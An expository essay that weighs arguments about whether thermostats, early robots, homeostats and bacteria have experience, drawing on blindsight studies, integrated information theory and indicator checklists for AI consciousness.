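Jonas (1966) held that even a single cell has "concern", an interest in its own continuation that is part of how it exists rather than a separate mental state. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), the philosopher Evan Thompson asks whether a cell must feel this concern. He defends the life–mind continuity thesis, which holds that the concepts needed to explain living things, such as individuality, agency and value, are also needed to explain minds. The thesis leaves open whether every living thing is sentient, by which Thompson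 means able to feel. He counts a state as a feeling only if it is pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral.

Thompson sets out a case for universal sentience, which in shortened form runs:

1. A system that must keep rebuilding itself to avoid falling apart, and that regulates itself accordingly, responds to events as good or bad for it.
2. Every living organism is such a system.
3. Responding to events as good or bad involves feeling attracted to some and repelled by others.
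4. So every living organism feels.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3. The first two premises summarise the account of agency that Thompson shares with Barandiaran and Di Paolo. They give a bacterium a point of view in one sense, because a fall in the sugar concentration is bad for its survival. They don't settle whether the fall feels bad to the bacterium. In 1987 the biologist Francisco Varela, who helped to develop this account of life, told the Dalai Lama that an amoeba is sentient in the sense that it distinguishes what it likes from what it doesn't. But he would not say that it was conscious of pain or pleasure.

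Biologists can explain how *E. coli* swims toward food in terms of its receptors and flagella, without mentioning feeling. Thompson therefore accepts that premise 3 is neither true by definition nor the best explanation of the behaviour. He adds that an immune system or an insect colony may also maintain itself in the required way, though people do not think of either as an individual that feels.

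In one reply, Thompson starts from Jonas's view that only a living being can recognise life. He thinks that because people's experience of being alive includes feeling, this view could justify attributing feeling to all organisms, though he grants that the argument is not scientific. The argument is also weak, because recognising something can require an ability that the thing itself lacks, as when a person uses eyesight to recognise a photograph.

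Thompson's other reply is more modest. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka complained that treating a cell's stress responses as feelings is "an axiom, not an argument". He answers that scientists may adopt an axiom and judge it by the models and experiments it leads to. That is reasonable, but it leaves the axiom unsupported until there are results.

Thompson ends undecided, and he is equally unconvinced by the case for restricting feeling to animals. Peter Godfrey-Smith had restricted it to animals partly because what bacteria do did not seem to him to involve feeling. Thompson, who had watched films of bacteria with the biologist Lynn Margulis, readily sees feeling in them. Both impressions are weak evidence, since viewers of Heider and Simmel's film readily saw a bully in a cardboard triangle.

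### Reber's sentient cells

The psychologist Arthur Reber is much more confident. Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The CBC theory and its entailments*, hold that life and sentience always go together and that every organism is conscious and self-aware. The initials stand for "cellular basis of consciousness". As Thompson reports it, the main argument is about behaviour:

1. Bacteria learn, remember and adjust to changing surroundings.
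2. Without feeling, behaviour can only be fixed, like a reflex.
3. So bacteria feel, and feeling began with the first cells.

Premise 2 is the doubtful step in this argument. Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020), in *Debunking a myth*, object that it ignores a third possibility, that cells are adaptable enough to produce complex actions without consciousness. The homeostat is also an awkward case for Reber. It recovered after Ashby joined two of its magnets with a glass fibre, a disturbance he had not planned for, which is hardly a fixed reflex. Yet on Reber's view the homeostat felt nothing, because it was not alive. He could reply that the homeostat searched blindly whereas bacteria learn, but he would then have to explain which kinds of flexibility require feeling, and why.

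Reber and the cell biologist František Baluška also point to anaesthetics. Some of the drugs that make people unconscious also stop plants and certain single-celled organisms from responding to stimuli. This is weak evidence that these organisms feel, because anaesthetics don't act only on feeling. They affect cells in many ways, so a cell that stops responding may simply have stopped working properly.

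In *Bacteria and the cellular basis of consciousness*, Woodruff rejects the theory partly because sentience adds nothing to the genetic explanation of how bacteria swim toward food. The same objection may count against human experience, since a complete account of the human brain might also explain everything people do without mentioning experience. But people know that they have experiences because they have them. Nobody has that kind of evidence about a bacterium, so a critic can fairly ask for another kind. In *Cell consciousness*, Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) conclude that the arguments for the theory either lack empirical evidence or conflict with established facts.

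If every cell feels, a human body contains trillions of sentient individuals, and their relation to the one person needs explaining. Reber and Baluška propose that each cell keeps its own sentience and contributes to the person's. Thompson compares this to Leibniz's example of the roar of the sea, to which every wave contributes although nobody hears the waves separately. The comparison illustrates the idea but does not explain how the cells' feelings combine into the person's.

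### Chalmers's thermostat

In 1996 the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind*, asked what it is like to be a thermostat. His thermostat, like McCarthy's, has three states. One leads to heating, one to cooling and one to no action. He calls such states information because each is one of several possibilities and makes a difference to what happens next. Information in this sense does not have to be about anything. His argument goes roughly as follows:

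1. In people, the distinctions within experience match distinctions that the brain makes and uses.
2. Mice, fish, slugs and finally thermostats make fewer distinctions, but they also use them to control what they do.
3. There is no plausible point on the way down at which experience would stop.
4. So a thermostat may well have an extremely simple kind of experience.

Chalmers suggests picturing the three experiences as a field that is all black, all white or all grey, but says even this is far too rich.

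The argument depends mostly on premise 3. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers had already looked for a point at which experience stops as systems get simpler. If experience required the ability to report it, dogs and cats would have none. Requiring the ability to think about one's own experiences also seems to rule out dogs. Complexity alone can't settle where experience stops, because it matters only for what it makes possible. Life has to be complex because adaptation and reproduction require complexity, but nobody has explained why experience would require it.

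Chalmers adds that experience seems to be either present or absent. If it began at some level of complexity, adding one part to a system without experience would give it experience, which he finds odd.

Godfrey-Smith and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel think experience can be partly present, so it could appear gradually somewhere between thermostats and mice without a first conscious system, just as no particular lost hair makes a man bald. Chalmers replies that baldness can be vague because it consists in facts about hairs, whereas he thinks experience does not consist in physical facts. Only people who share his dualism will find this reply persuasive. He also allows that simple systems may have only "protophenomenal" properties, ingredients out of which experience could gradually form. That would avoid a sudden start, but the thermostat might then have no experience in the ordinary sense.

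He does not claim to have proved that thermostats have experiences, and he is much more confident of his dualism than of panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind or something like one.

Chalmers's argument does not depend on the thermostat's having a goal. Suppose an electrician disconnects it from the heating and cooling and wires it so that each of its three states lights a different coloured lamp. It no longer regulates anything, but its three states still have three different effects, so the argument gives it the same simple experiences as before. Chalmers accepts that experience may also accompany processes in a compact-disc player, a stomach or an electron. He expects only a very restricted group of subjects to qualify as agents, so on this view most experience in the universe occurs without agency.

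Chalmers considers narrowing the rule so that information counts only if a system amplifies it enough to have large effects. The tortoise might still qualify, because a small change in the current through its first valve could stop the steering motor.

### Integrated information and the two valves

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, is more selective. It considers only the effects that a system's parts have on one another:

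1. A system has experience to the degree that its parts, acting together, determine its own past and future states more than they would separately.
2. Some simple feedback systems do this to a small degree.
3. So those systems have a small amount of experience.

Tononi calls the quantity Φ (phi). To calculate it, one first works out how much information the system's present state gives about its previous and next states. One then divides the system in two, replaces the signals from one side to the other with random noise, and works out how much of that information is lost. Φ is the smallest loss across all possible divisions. If some division loses no information, Φ is zero and the system does not count as a whole.

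A simplified calculation that covers only the next state shows why the wiring matters. It uses two valves, A and B, each either on or off. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether a valve will be on.

| Wiring | What the present state reveals about the next | Loss if noise replaces A's signal to B | Loss if noise replaces B's signal to A | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drives B, and outside light drives A | B's state, 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
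| Each drives the other | Both states, 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Walter's tortoise had the first kind of wiring while it pursued a lamp, so its two valves would score zero. When its shell touched something, it had the second kind. If the two valves are the right parts to consider, the theory implies that the tortoise had a trace of experience while butting against a stool, but none while pursuing the lamp.

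A real verdict would require much more information than Walter's circuit diagram contains. It would depend on how each valve responds to every combination of states, including those that never occurred in normal running, and on the length of time over which the response is measured. Stray influences could also change the result. If both valves drew on one battery, a change in the second might slightly affect the first, and the light-seeking circuit would no longer score exactly zero.

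The system's boundary is also uncertain, since the motors moved the photocell and so changed the light that reached the first valve, forming a loop through the wheels and the room. Khadangi (2026) notes in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* that integrated information theory determines a system's causal organisation and its boundary together. In practice, one has to compare overlapping candidates, such as the valves alone or the valves with the relays and motors, and choose the one with the highest Φ.

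Elshatlawy and colleagues remark that, under integrated information theory, a thermostat could have an extremely rudimentary form of consciousness. But the temperature reading alone determines the thermostat's next state, so the thermostat can affect its own future only through the heater and the air. Any integrated information would therefore belong to the heated room as a whole.

Because Φ depends on wiring, two machines can behave alike and score differently. A rotating drum with metal contacts could have switched the tortoise's relays back and forth at an obstacle, as the valves did, and the tortoise would have butted and turned in the same way. But signals would have run only from the drum to the relays. Similarly, Battle's robot simulated two homeostat units in a program, so its score would depend on the connections in its computer chip, not on those between the simulated units.

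Φ also does not depend on whether a system reaches a goal. The two-unit homeostat whose needles ran away from the centre would score above zero, because each unit affected the other. If unit 1 had affected unit 2 but unit 2 had not affected unit 1, the needles would have settled at the centre and the pair would have scored zero.

The first premise is the controversial one. Reber and colleagues report that 124 scholars, including Dennett, called the theory pseudoscience in 2023. Thompson says that it relies on doubtful axioms and attributes consciousness to inorganic systems that we have no other reason to think are conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave an extreme example in 2014. He argued that a large enough network of simple logic gates doing nothing useful could score higher than a human brain on the theory's measure of consciousness.

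Tononi accepted consequences of this kind. He and his supporters prefer to judge the theory by cases involving people, who can report what they experience. People who lose the cerebellum, which purpose tremor had led Wiener to think about, remain conscious even though it contains most of the brain's neurons. The theory explains this by the cerebellum's wiring, which consists largely of separate modules with few loops between them. This is some evidence that integration matters in a brain, where much else is going on, but very little evidence that integration is enough for experience in a pair of valves.

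### Levin's scale

*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) places machines, cells and animals on one scale according to the most efficient way to change what they do. Changing what a mechanical clock does requires altering its parts, while a thermostat needs only a new target. A trainer can change a dog's behavior with rewards and punishments without knowing how its brain stores the lesson, and a good argument may change what a person does. Each method requires less knowledge of the mechanism than the one before.

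The tortoise belongs near the clock by this test, because Walter would have had to alter its circuit to change the brightness it approached. The homeostat belongs nearer the dog, because Ashby could train it by punishment without knowing which setting it would end up with. These are claims about competence, which experiments can test. Punishment changed the homeostat's wiring, but that does not show that the machine felt pain.

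Levin discusses experience separately and more tentatively. His argument is roughly this:

1. Goal-directed competence comes in degrees, from very simple systems to people.
2. Experience depends on the body, and bodies change gradually, both in evolution and as an embryo develops.
3. Whatever depends on something that changes gradually also comes in degrees, with no point at which it begins.
4. So even very simple goal-directed systems have some experience.

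Premise 3 is not always true. Water warms gradually but begins to boil at a particular temperature. Something that comes in degrees can also start from nothing, as a savings account can grow from zero a penny at a time.

Levin asks anyone who believes that consciousness starts suddenly to name the smallest bodily change that would produce it. He suspects that the scale of consciousness has no true zero, because even particles seem to have a minimal degree of goal-directedness. The challenge is fair, but failing to find a threshold does not show that there isn't one. Levin also doubts that observation from outside can settle anything definite about consciousness, and says he cannot show that any other view of it is better or worse than his.

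In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) keep the scale of competence but claim less about experience. They call a thermostat an agent and say that an agent need not be conscious. They list consciousness, along with persistence, learning and language, among 26 characteristics that may make an agent more intelligent. They reject panpsychism and believe that experience emerges at some point on the scale, though they have no clear view of why or how. Such a starting point is hard to reconcile with a scale that has no zero. Since they don't claim that every agent has experience, someone can accept everything they say about the thermostat's competence and still deny that it feels anything.

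### Which systems the arguments cover

The table shows where each argument, if it succeeded, would give a reason to believe that a system has experience.

| Argument | Thermostat | Tortoise | Homeostat | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, as Thompson sets it out | No | No | No | Yes |
| Life, in Reber's version | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chalmers's, from information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
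| Integrated information theory | Only together with the heater and the room | Perhaps only while touching something | Yes, if its units affect one another | Probably, since its chemistry contains many loops |
| Levin's, from continuity | Yes, minimally | Yes, minimally | Yes, minimally | Yes |

Thompson sets artificial sentience aside, but his first premise concerns self-maintenance and does not specify a chemistry, so a machine that had to keep rebuilding itself could satisfy it. Ashby's homeostat could not, because its magnets and valves did not depend on its behaviour to stay intact. This holds even if Šekrst is right that Ashby's essential variables are internal norms. Reber's theory would exclude even the self-rebuilding machine unless it counted as alive.

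Only Levin's argument would imply that a thermostat has experience because it pursues a goal. Thompson and Reber hold that regulating a room's temperature is not enough for experience, and Chalmers and Tononi treat it as irrelevant.

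## Arguments that experience needs more than agency

Walter's tortoise moved as it did because of two valves, two relays and two motors. The current from the photocell to the steering motor explains why it turned away from a bright lamp, without any need to assume that it felt dazzled. Many people conclude that it felt nothing. Others look for what the tortoise lacked, either by studying people whose eyes guide their movements although they report seeing nothing, or by proposing a further capacity that a system needs before it can have experience.

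### The argument from sufficiency

The argument from the tortoise's circuit has three steps:

1. The circuit and the room together explain everything the tortoise did.
2. The explanation does not mention experience.
3. So nothing the tortoise did is a reason to think that it had any.

Even if the tortoise's behaviour can be fully explained without mentioning experience, it does not follow that the tortoise had none, although people often draw that conclusion. A complete explanation of how an engine turns a car's wheels does not mention the car's colour, but the car still has one. The conclusion needs another premise, such as that we should not believe in anything our explanations do not need.

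That premise causes trouble when we apply it to animals and people. The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen thought a full explanation of an animal's behaviour covers its evolutionary history, usefulness, development and mechanism. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, point out that on this view we can explain an elephant's adaptations without assuming that it is conscious. The philosopher Jerry Fodor said much the same of people. Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, quotes him as saying that consciousness "seems to be among the chronically unemployed", since as far as anybody knows our minds could do everything just as well without it. If a full physical account of the brain left experience out, we would have to deny, given the extra premise, that people have any.

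One way to avoid this is to say that experience is itself a physical process in the brain. A complete account of the brain would then describe experience even if it never used the word, just as an account of the moving molecules in a kettle describes its heat. But the tortoise's circuit diagram might also describe an experience without naming it, and we couldn't tell whether it did without knowing which process to look for.

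Humphrey answers differently, arguing that natural selection could have favoured experience only if it changed what animals did, so an account of their behaviour that left it out would be incomplete. He thinks experience gives an animal a self that matters to it. That would separate animals from the tortoise, whose behaviour Walter could produce without knowing how to produce experience. But Humphrey assumes from the start that experience is not just a by-product of a complex brain, and Fodor's remark puts that assumption in doubt.

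The safest version of the argument therefore only removes a reason to believe that the tortoise felt something, and doesn't show that it felt nothing. To go further, researchers can compare cases in which a person does the same thing with and without conscious experience.

### Walking round obstacles unseen

Before 1972, the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz removed the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, from a monkey named Helen. She seemed completely blind until Humphrey, then his student, coaxed her into reaching for pieces of apple. Seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor.

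Helen could not say what she saw, so Weiskrantz studied a man known as DB. Surgeons had removed part of the same area on one side of his brain. DB insisted he saw nothing in the affected part of his field of view, but when Weiskrantz pressed him to guess, he could tell where an object was and what shape it had. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight.

Another patient, TN, lost his visual cortex on both sides in two strokes. Scientific American's *Blindsight* describes how researchers led by Beatrice de Gelder persuaded him to walk down a hallway without his white cane. They had put barriers in the way, and he went around them. *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008) concludes that other pathways in the brain can support such skills without any awareness of what is seen. CORDIS's *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly* calls it extremely unlikely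 that TN used echoes, because the hallway was silent.

The tortoise turned only after bumping into an obstacle. If TN avoided the barriers without experiencing them, then navigating better than the tortoise is still poor evidence of visual experience. But TN, like Wiener's person picking up a pencil, was otherwise conscious, so his case cannot show that something with no experience at all can act.

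### Whether the patients really saw nothing

Patients usually have to say whether they saw something, and one with a faint impression may say no. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested this with GR, a 31-year-old woman who had become blind in the upper right part of her visual field after a brain haemorrhage. On each trial a triangle, circle or square appeared for between 60 milliseconds and a second. She pressed one button to say whether she had seen it and another to say which figure it was.

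GR reported not seeing 26 of the 33 figures shown in her blind area, and she identified 12 of those 26 correctly. Overgaard and colleagues count this as blindsight. It is a weak case, because guessing among three figures would give about 9 correct answers on average, and 12 or more roughly one time in eight. Her performance over all 33 trials was clearly better than chance, but part of that came from the 7 figures she reported seeing, 6 of which she identified correctly.

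GR then repeated the task with four possible answers: not seen, a weak glimpse, an almost clear image and a clear image. This time her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported, in both the blind and healthy areas. When Overgaard and colleagues counted only "clear image" as seeing, the results looked almost the same as with the two buttons. They concluded that GR had weak conscious vision and had been setting her standard for "seen" too high.

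The result is suggestive, but it comes from one patient and a few dozen trials. GR had also practised using the scale and discussed it with the experimenters beforehand, which may have made her reports more accurate or may have taught her to report confident guesses as glimpses.

Others have found the same pattern. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, a 2026 paper, notes that blindsight seems to disappear in studies that use graded scales, though it doesn't rule blindsight out. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness* (Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues, 2025) tested eight people with blindness caused by brain damage. All eight reported at least a few experiences in the blind area, and four did so on more than a tenth of trials. One of them sensed movement there but "could not see anything". This shows that a blind area is seldom completely blank, but the study did not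 select people who had blindsight, and it could measure how well people told the targets apart in the blind area only for the two who regularly noticed them.

*The nature of blindsight*, a 2022 review, presents evidence on the other side. Some patients are better at choosing between two stimuli than at saying whether a stimulus was present, even after a correction for cautious answering. One patient, GY, could report which way something in his blind area pointed, but he did no better than chance when the experimenters asked him to give the opposite answer. He could use the information to respond directly, but apparently not to follow a new rule.

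In people, a failure like GY's may be a sign of missing awareness. The same task would be a poor test for a machine, because crossing two wires is enough to make a light-seeker do the opposite and turn away from light.

TN's case has also become less clear. De Gelder, Humphrey and Pegna (2024) report in *On the bright side of blindsight* that he could detect coloured objects, particularly red ones, slowly and with effort, and that he said he was fully aware of the colour. Humphrey thinks TN knew what was in front of him but had no visual sensation of it. If so, asking patients whether they were "aware" of something mixes two questions, whether they could use the information and whether there was anything it was like to see it.

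These patients show that skilled action can survive even when visual experience is almost entirely lost. A theory on which guiding an action is enough for normal vision has to explain this. But the patients have not yet provided a clear case of skilled action guided by something the person did not experience at all.

### Unlimited associative learning

Some researchers look for the point in evolution by which experience had certainly begun. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka do this by analogy with life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they mostly agree on a list of features that together would be enough for it, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction. The chemist Tibor Gánti looked for one ability that requires the whole list, and chose heredity that can vary without practical limit.

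Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, do the same for experience. They list eight features that they think would be enough for it in a living thing:

- sharing information across the brain
- perceiving whole objects
- selective attention
- representing the world and the body
- combining information over time
- evaluating things as good or bad
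- acting with a body
- telling oneself apart from everything else

Agency is therefore only one of the eight items. They think a single ability, unlimited associative learning, requires all eight. This ability has five requirements of its own, and the table applies these five to Walter's conditioned-reflex circuit, CORA, and to Shannon's maze machine.

| Requirement | What the learner must do | CORA | Maze machine |
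|---|---|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | Learn about a pattern, such as a black-and-yellow thing that buzzes | Fails, since it detected a single pitch | Fails, since it detected only contact |
| Novel stimuli | Learn about something with no built-in or previously learned meaning | Passes for one sound, which Walter had tuned it to detect | Fails, since contact with a barrier or the goal had a fixed effect |
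| Second-order conditioning | Use one learned signal to learn about another | Fails, since only a light or a touch could train it | Fails, since it learned exits one square at a time and linked no signals |
| Trace conditioning | Link two signals with a gap between them | Passes for a short gap | Fails, since it linked no signals |
| Flexible values | Quickly change how good or bad something counts as | Fails, since its association could only strengthen or fade | Fails, since the terminal was always the goal |

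CORA bridged the gap between whistle and bump because its circuit prolonged the whistle's signal for a moment. A slowly fading voltage is enough to bridge a short gap, although an animal that learns across a gap is supposed to need something like working memory. Meeting one requirement is therefore weak evidence of the eight features, and Birch and colleagues rely on all five requirements together. They admit that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested any animal for all five at once, though rats, pigeons, goldfish, honey bees and fruit flies had passed some of the tests separately.

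Ordinary conditioning, which CORA imitated, would not be a good marker of experience even in an animal. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, cites evidence that people can learn a surprising amount about stimuli they do not consciously perceive.

Failing the test doesn't show that a machine lacks experience, because unlimited associative learning is only a positive marker, meaning that its presence can be evidence of experience in an animal but its absence is not evidence against it. Passing the test wouldn't show that a machine has experience either. Birch and colleagues consider an artificial system that can learn in this open-ended way but lacks most of the eight features. They argue that it would owe its ability to the living people who designed it, as a computer virus owes its ability to copy itself to a programmer, and that their marker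 applies to living organisms, in which the ability evolved.

This protects the theory from a counterexample, but it also prevents the test from showing whether any machine has experience. The behaviour identifies the animals, but the conclusion that they have experience depends on the claim that a living brain can learn in this way only through processes that are together enough for experience.

Researchers can test that claim in people. If someone does not experience a stimulus, they should be unable to do the advanced kinds of learning with it, though simple conditioning may still work. People with blindsight should therefore fail tests of advanced learning when the stimulus is in their blind area. Humphrey cites research by Takashi Isa and colleagues that seems to count against this prediction, because monkeys with blindsight could use working memory and learn associations. The theory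 allows simple forms of associative learning without experience, so that result alone would not refute it, but working memory is harder to explain. A defender could answer that the monkeys had some experience, and the test would then be open to the same dispute as GR's.

In 2025 Jablonka and Ginsburg connected their marker more closely to goals. They think this sort of learning implies that an animal represents the link between an action and its outcome, and also represents the outcome as a goal. This is a much stricter standard for goal-directed behaviour than recovery from disturbances alone. The homeostat recovered from a reversed connection without representing the result of any change it made.

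### Other places to draw the line

Humphrey thinks experience began much later, when warm-blooded animals evolved about 200 million years ago. In his view, a sensation needs a self-sustaining loop of activity between the motor and sensory parts of the brain. Nerves conduct about 5 per cent faster for each extra degree, so warming a brain from 15 to 37 degrees nearly triples their speed. Faster signals make such loops easier to sustain. He thinks parrots and dogs have sensations, while bees, frogs and octopuses have a "cognitive" consciousness that lets them use information without feeling anything.

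Humphrey and Ginsburg and Jablonka therefore disagree about whether bees have experience, though they mostly agree about what bees can do. Humphrey also appeals to behaviour. He looks for animals that seek out sensations for pleasure or understand what others feel, and finds no sign of either in octopuses. But he takes these activities as the signs of experience because of his theory that experience exists to create a self. *How to Live in the Moment*, a 2025 paper on method, argues that evolutionary reasoning alone cannot test such theories, which also need evidence from experiments on humans and other animals.

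In his 2020 book *Metazoa*, Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that animals became subjects as they evolved into mobile, unified agents. When an animal moves, what it senses changes, and it has to distinguish those changes from the ones caused by events around it. Doing so gives it a perspective, with a division between itself and everything else. Walter's tortoise also changed what its photocell received by moving, but it had no means of making that distinction, so the reflection of its own headlamp in a mirror could make it jig.

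Godfrey-Smith also gives weight to how nervous systems work, including the large-scale electrical rhythms that spread across them. He doubts that a computer simulating a brain would have the same kind of activity. So a robot that did track the effects of its own movements would have part of what he is looking for, but not necessarily enough.

Jonathan Birch thinks society has to decide how to treat animals before these disputes are settled. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls a system a sentience candidate if there is a realistic possibility, given the evidence, that it can feel. He thinks people should then take precautions in proportion to the risk, with panels of ordinary citizens helping to decide which ones are reasonable. He had earlier led a review for the British government of the evidence on octopuses, crabs and their relatives, and British law now recognises these animals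 as sentient.

A low threshold makes sense for a precaution, because boiling a lobster that can feel is a worse mistake than sparing one that can't. But the threshold is a rule about how to act, and calling an animal a candidate doesn't make it more likely to feel anything. The robot tortoise would be a poor candidate, since its behaviour is easy to explain and few theories with experimental support imply that its circuit would be enough for experience.

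### Checklists for machines

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published a list of 14 indicators of consciousness for AI systems in 2023, and developed the method further in a 2025 paper. They drew the indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and assumed that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. Two indicators concern action. The agency indicator requires a system to learn from feedback and choose its outputs to pursue goals, especially where goals compete. The embodiment indicator requires it to model how its outputs affect its inputs and to use that model.

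A thermostat fails both indicators because it neither learns nor models anything. Shannon's maze machine comes close to meeting the agency indicator because it learned from barriers how to reach its goal, but it had no competing goals. Even if it had clearly met that indicator, it would have met only one of the 14.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, drop the assumption that computation is enough. They sort theories into five levels by what matters in each: outward behaviour, computation, the physical influence of a system's parts on one another, self-maintenance, or the system's interaction with its surroundings. Each level has its own indicators, 37 in all. The last two levels include demanding forms of agency. For example, "embodied agency" requires a system to act on its sense of its own condition in ways that keep it going.

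Chandaria and colleagues credit a thermostat with two of the 37 indicators (a response that suits the situation and a form of self-regulation) and call even this charitable. Crediting it with self-regulation is especially generous, because a thermostat regulates the room, not itself. Khadangi's related objection to indicator lists in general is that adding indicators together assumes they all belong to one thing.

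The model gives the thermostat a 0.000 probability of being conscious. It calculates a probability for each of five levels and averages them, giving more weight to the levels the user thinks are more likely to be the right ones. The thermostat scores close to zero on all five, so changing the weights makes no difference.

The weights given to the levels matter a great deal when a system does well on some and badly on others. In a deliberately generous assessment of a large language model, Chandaria and colleagues credit it with most of the indicators for behaviour and computation but almost none of the rest.

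| Weight on behaviour and computation together | Language model, generous reading | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 0.793 | 0.000 |
| 40 per cent (all levels equal) | 0.397 | 0.000 |
| About 10 per cent | 0.099 | 0.000 |

The language model scores nearly 1 on the two levels whose weight is in the left-hand column and nearly 0 on the others, so its result is always about 0.99 times that weight. The evidence is the same in every row. With equal weights, a sceptical reading of the same system gives 0.005.

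The thermostat's result does not depend on these weights, but it does depend on how strongly each missing indicator counts. The last level has eight indicators, and the thermostat has none of them. If the odds start even, they fall to 1 to 256 when each absence halves them, and to 1 to 100 million when each absence divides them by ten. Chandaria and colleagues took their indicator ratings from an earlier model and deliberately made each one count for more.

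They also treat the indicators at each level as independent evidence. A thermostat lacks several of them because it has no body to move around, so their independence is doubtful. If the eight absences counted as a single piece of evidence that halved the odds, the probability at that level would be one in three, before taking the other levels into account.

Chandaria and colleagues included the thermostat to check that the model gave a sensible answer, so its score is not independent evidence that thermostats feel nothing. The five weights also do not cover every view. Chalmers's argument requires only a few states that affect what happens next, and a thermostat has those. Someone who gave a 5 per cent chance to the view that such states are enough for experience would have to give the thermostat at least a 5 per cent chance of having experience, however many of the 37 indicators it lacked.
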